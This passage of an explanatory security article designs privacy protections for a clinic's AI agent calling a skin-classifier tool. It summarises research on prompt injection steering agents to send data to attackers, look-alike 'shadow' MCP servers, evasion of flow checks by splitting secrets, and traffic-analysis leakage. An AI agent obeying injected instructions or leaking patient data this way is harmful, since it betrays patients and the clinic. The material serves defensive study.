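The attack is far from practical. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest settings of the current American encryption standards built on related problems. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. Ryan (2026) also concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms don't break this kind of cryptography.

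The result may still matter more for HE than for those standards, because the attack's advantage grows with $n$. The standards keep $n$ at 256 and add polynomials for greater security, while HE schemes usually increase $n$, which was 16,384 in the earlier example. CIRG doesn't discuss HE or estimate the resources the attack would need against it, so how much this matters is an open question. CIRG also mentions separate recent attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

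An attacker can store encrypted photographs until they can be decrypted, and a photograph can stay sensitive for decades. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, points out that data collected today could still cause damage if someone decrypts it in ten years. CIRG recommends building systems whose encryption scheme can be replaced quickly. That would protect the clinic's future photographs, but not the ones an attacker had already copied.

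### An agent that sends data to the wrong place

HE and TEEs protect data on its way to a recipient and during the computation, but the agent often chooses the recipient. A TEE doesn't stop an injected instruction from making the agent send the photograph to an attacker. With HE, the encrypted photograph would be useless to the attacker, but the agent could send the original file or the decrypted diagnosis instead.

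Checking what the agent tells the user won't reliably catch data leaking through its tool calls. *Silent Egress* (2026) examined agents' network traffic instead of their answers and found that sensitive data could leave this way without any sign in the text. The attacker may also imitate a tool that the clinic already uses. Gaire and colleagues describe "shadow" MCP servers with names similar to those of trusted servers, so that agents send their calls to the wrong server.

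The problem is worse when an agent has several tools, because an answer from one can influence what the agent sends to another. Maloyan and Namiot ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all now old models. Attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% with equivalent tools connected directly. In another test, attacks from a hostile server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the agent's only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

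AttestMCP tries to prevent this by asking the user before data passes from one server to another. Maloyan and Namiot report that it reduced the success rate of attacks between servers to 8.7%, and of all attacks to 12.4%. These results may come from a stricter setting that blocks all such transfers, because their comparison of the two settings gives a success rate of 8.7% for the stricter one and 31.7% for the default, which asks the user. The stricter setting also reduced the share of tasks completed from 94.2% to 61.8%, while the share under the default was 87.4%. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read every request carefully.

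*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which instead checks each tool call against rules about which information may go where. It increased latency by 37% and cost $0.017 per run, partly because it makes additional language model calls. An attacker might still get past such a check by splitting one secret across several messages that each look harmless. The clinic can use a simpler rule: photographs may go only to the approved classifier. Ordinary software can enforce this rule without judging what a message means.

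### What encrypted traffic reveals

TLS doesn't hide which server the clinic contacts, so an eavesdropper could guess from the name `skin-tool.example` alone that someone is having a mole checked. Homomorphic encryption (HE) may make the call easier to recognise, since few other requests from a clinic would upload 100 MB at once.

A research agent gives away more because it visits many sites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visited 70 to 140 web domains for each question. From the domain names and the timing of the visits, they recovered over 73% of the meaning of users' prompts, by a measure they designed. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits. Running the agent locally doesn't help, because the visits then come directly from the user's connection. The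 attack assumes the user has no VPN and doesn't encrypt the lookups and connection messages that reveal domain names.

Message patterns can reveal information even without names. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on the number of packets and bytes that passed between users and agents in short slices of time. It recognised five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and which of 50 agents someone was using with 86.7%. The agents people use also reveal something about their work. For simulated users in occupations where language models are most useful, the correct occupational group out of 12 was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real people, based on which agents they preferred.

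In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents work on ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning and contract analysis. An observer could identify the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The conditions favoured the observer, who knew all ten possibilities in advance and had labelled examples of each. The agents also all used the same small model.

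Other tests have been less successful. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tried 13 existing methods on 3,114 agent runs. The best method identified which of five broad scenarios a run belonged to 72.7% of the time. The methods tested on single actions, such as a search or a page download, picked the right one of 47 groups only 35.5–46.2% of the time. They often confused similar kinds of retrieval. But Li and colleagues hid the IP addresses, so a real observer could probably do better.

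Together, these studies suggest that an observer can often tell what kind of work an agent is doing but can't reliably tell what each call does. Answers sent a word or so at a time can reveal more. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack by Weiss and colleagues that used the sizes of these pieces to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. It adds that such attacks require access to the network path and separate training for each agent and provider.

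*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that an agent's legitimate actions can also reveal private information to the websites it visits, even if the agent never sends that information explicitly. For instance, if a booking site offers both a routine skin check and an urgent cancer appointment, the agent's choice reveals something about the user's health. Filters that look for sensitive text would miss this.

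Jeong and colleagues found that measures such as sending decoy traffic or visiting fewer specialised sites made their attack only 29% less effective on average.

### A combined design for the clinic's call

No one method stops all seven attackers, but the clinic can combine several. Suppose it runs the agent software and a vault on two of its own computers, and rents the language model. The software gives the model only the photograph's file location. The classifier runs in a TEE, and the call goes as follows:

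1. The clinic's software replaces the patient number with a random reference and removes hidden details from the photograph's file, such as the time and place.
2. The model asks for a skin check. Fixed rules outside the model allow the photograph to go only to the approved classifier.
3. The software checks the classifier's attestation report and a certificate showing that a known organisation runs the chip. It then encrypts the photograph with the public key in the report.
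4. The vault adds a DPoP token and proof, and also signs the encrypted photograph.
5. A relay that carries traffic for many customers forwards the request, padded to a standard size.
6. The software decrypts the answer and shows it to the doctor without passing it to the model.

The rules have to be applied before the photograph is encrypted because nothing further along can inspect it. The extra signature in step 4 stops a gateway from replacing the encrypted photograph with another one, which a DPoP proof alone wouldn't do. Until MCP supports DPoP, the vault would have to use a short-lived bearer token instead.

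| Layer | Attacker it addresses | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Random reference and cleaned file | Curious tool operator | The photograph itself |
| Fixed rules on destinations | Author of a prompt injection | Misuse of the approved classifier, and leaks of data the rules don't cover |
| Vault with a DPoP key | Gateway, tool operator and anyone who reads their logs | Calls that an intruder makes through the vault |
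| Classifier in an attested TEE | Tool operator, gateway and cloud operator | Flaws in the chip or the approved code |
| Certificate for the chip | Someone who forges reports with a key from their own server | Physical attacks by the hosting organisation's staff |
| Relay and padding | Observer of sizes and timing | The time of each call, and the destination if the relay shares its records |
| Attestation and test photographs | Server that returns false results | Rare errors, and mistakes in the approved classifier |

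The test photographs are ones for which the clinic already knows the right answer. It can mix them in with patients' photographs, and the operator can't tell them apart because all of them are encrypted. If the server made up one answer in ten and each made-up answer was recognisably wrong, 22 tests would catch it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

If the clinic is more worried about physical attacks than delay, it can use HE for the photograph instead of the TEE. It would no longer need to trust the chip or its custodian to keep the photograph secret. But it would lose the evidence about which classifier ran, so it would have to rely more on the test photographs.

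With either choice, the rented model's provider still learns that a doctor asked for a skin check. The clinic's computers hold the unencrypted photograph, the diagnosis and the list that links references to patients. An intruder who took over the computer that runs the agent software could read the photographs there and call the classifier through the vault.
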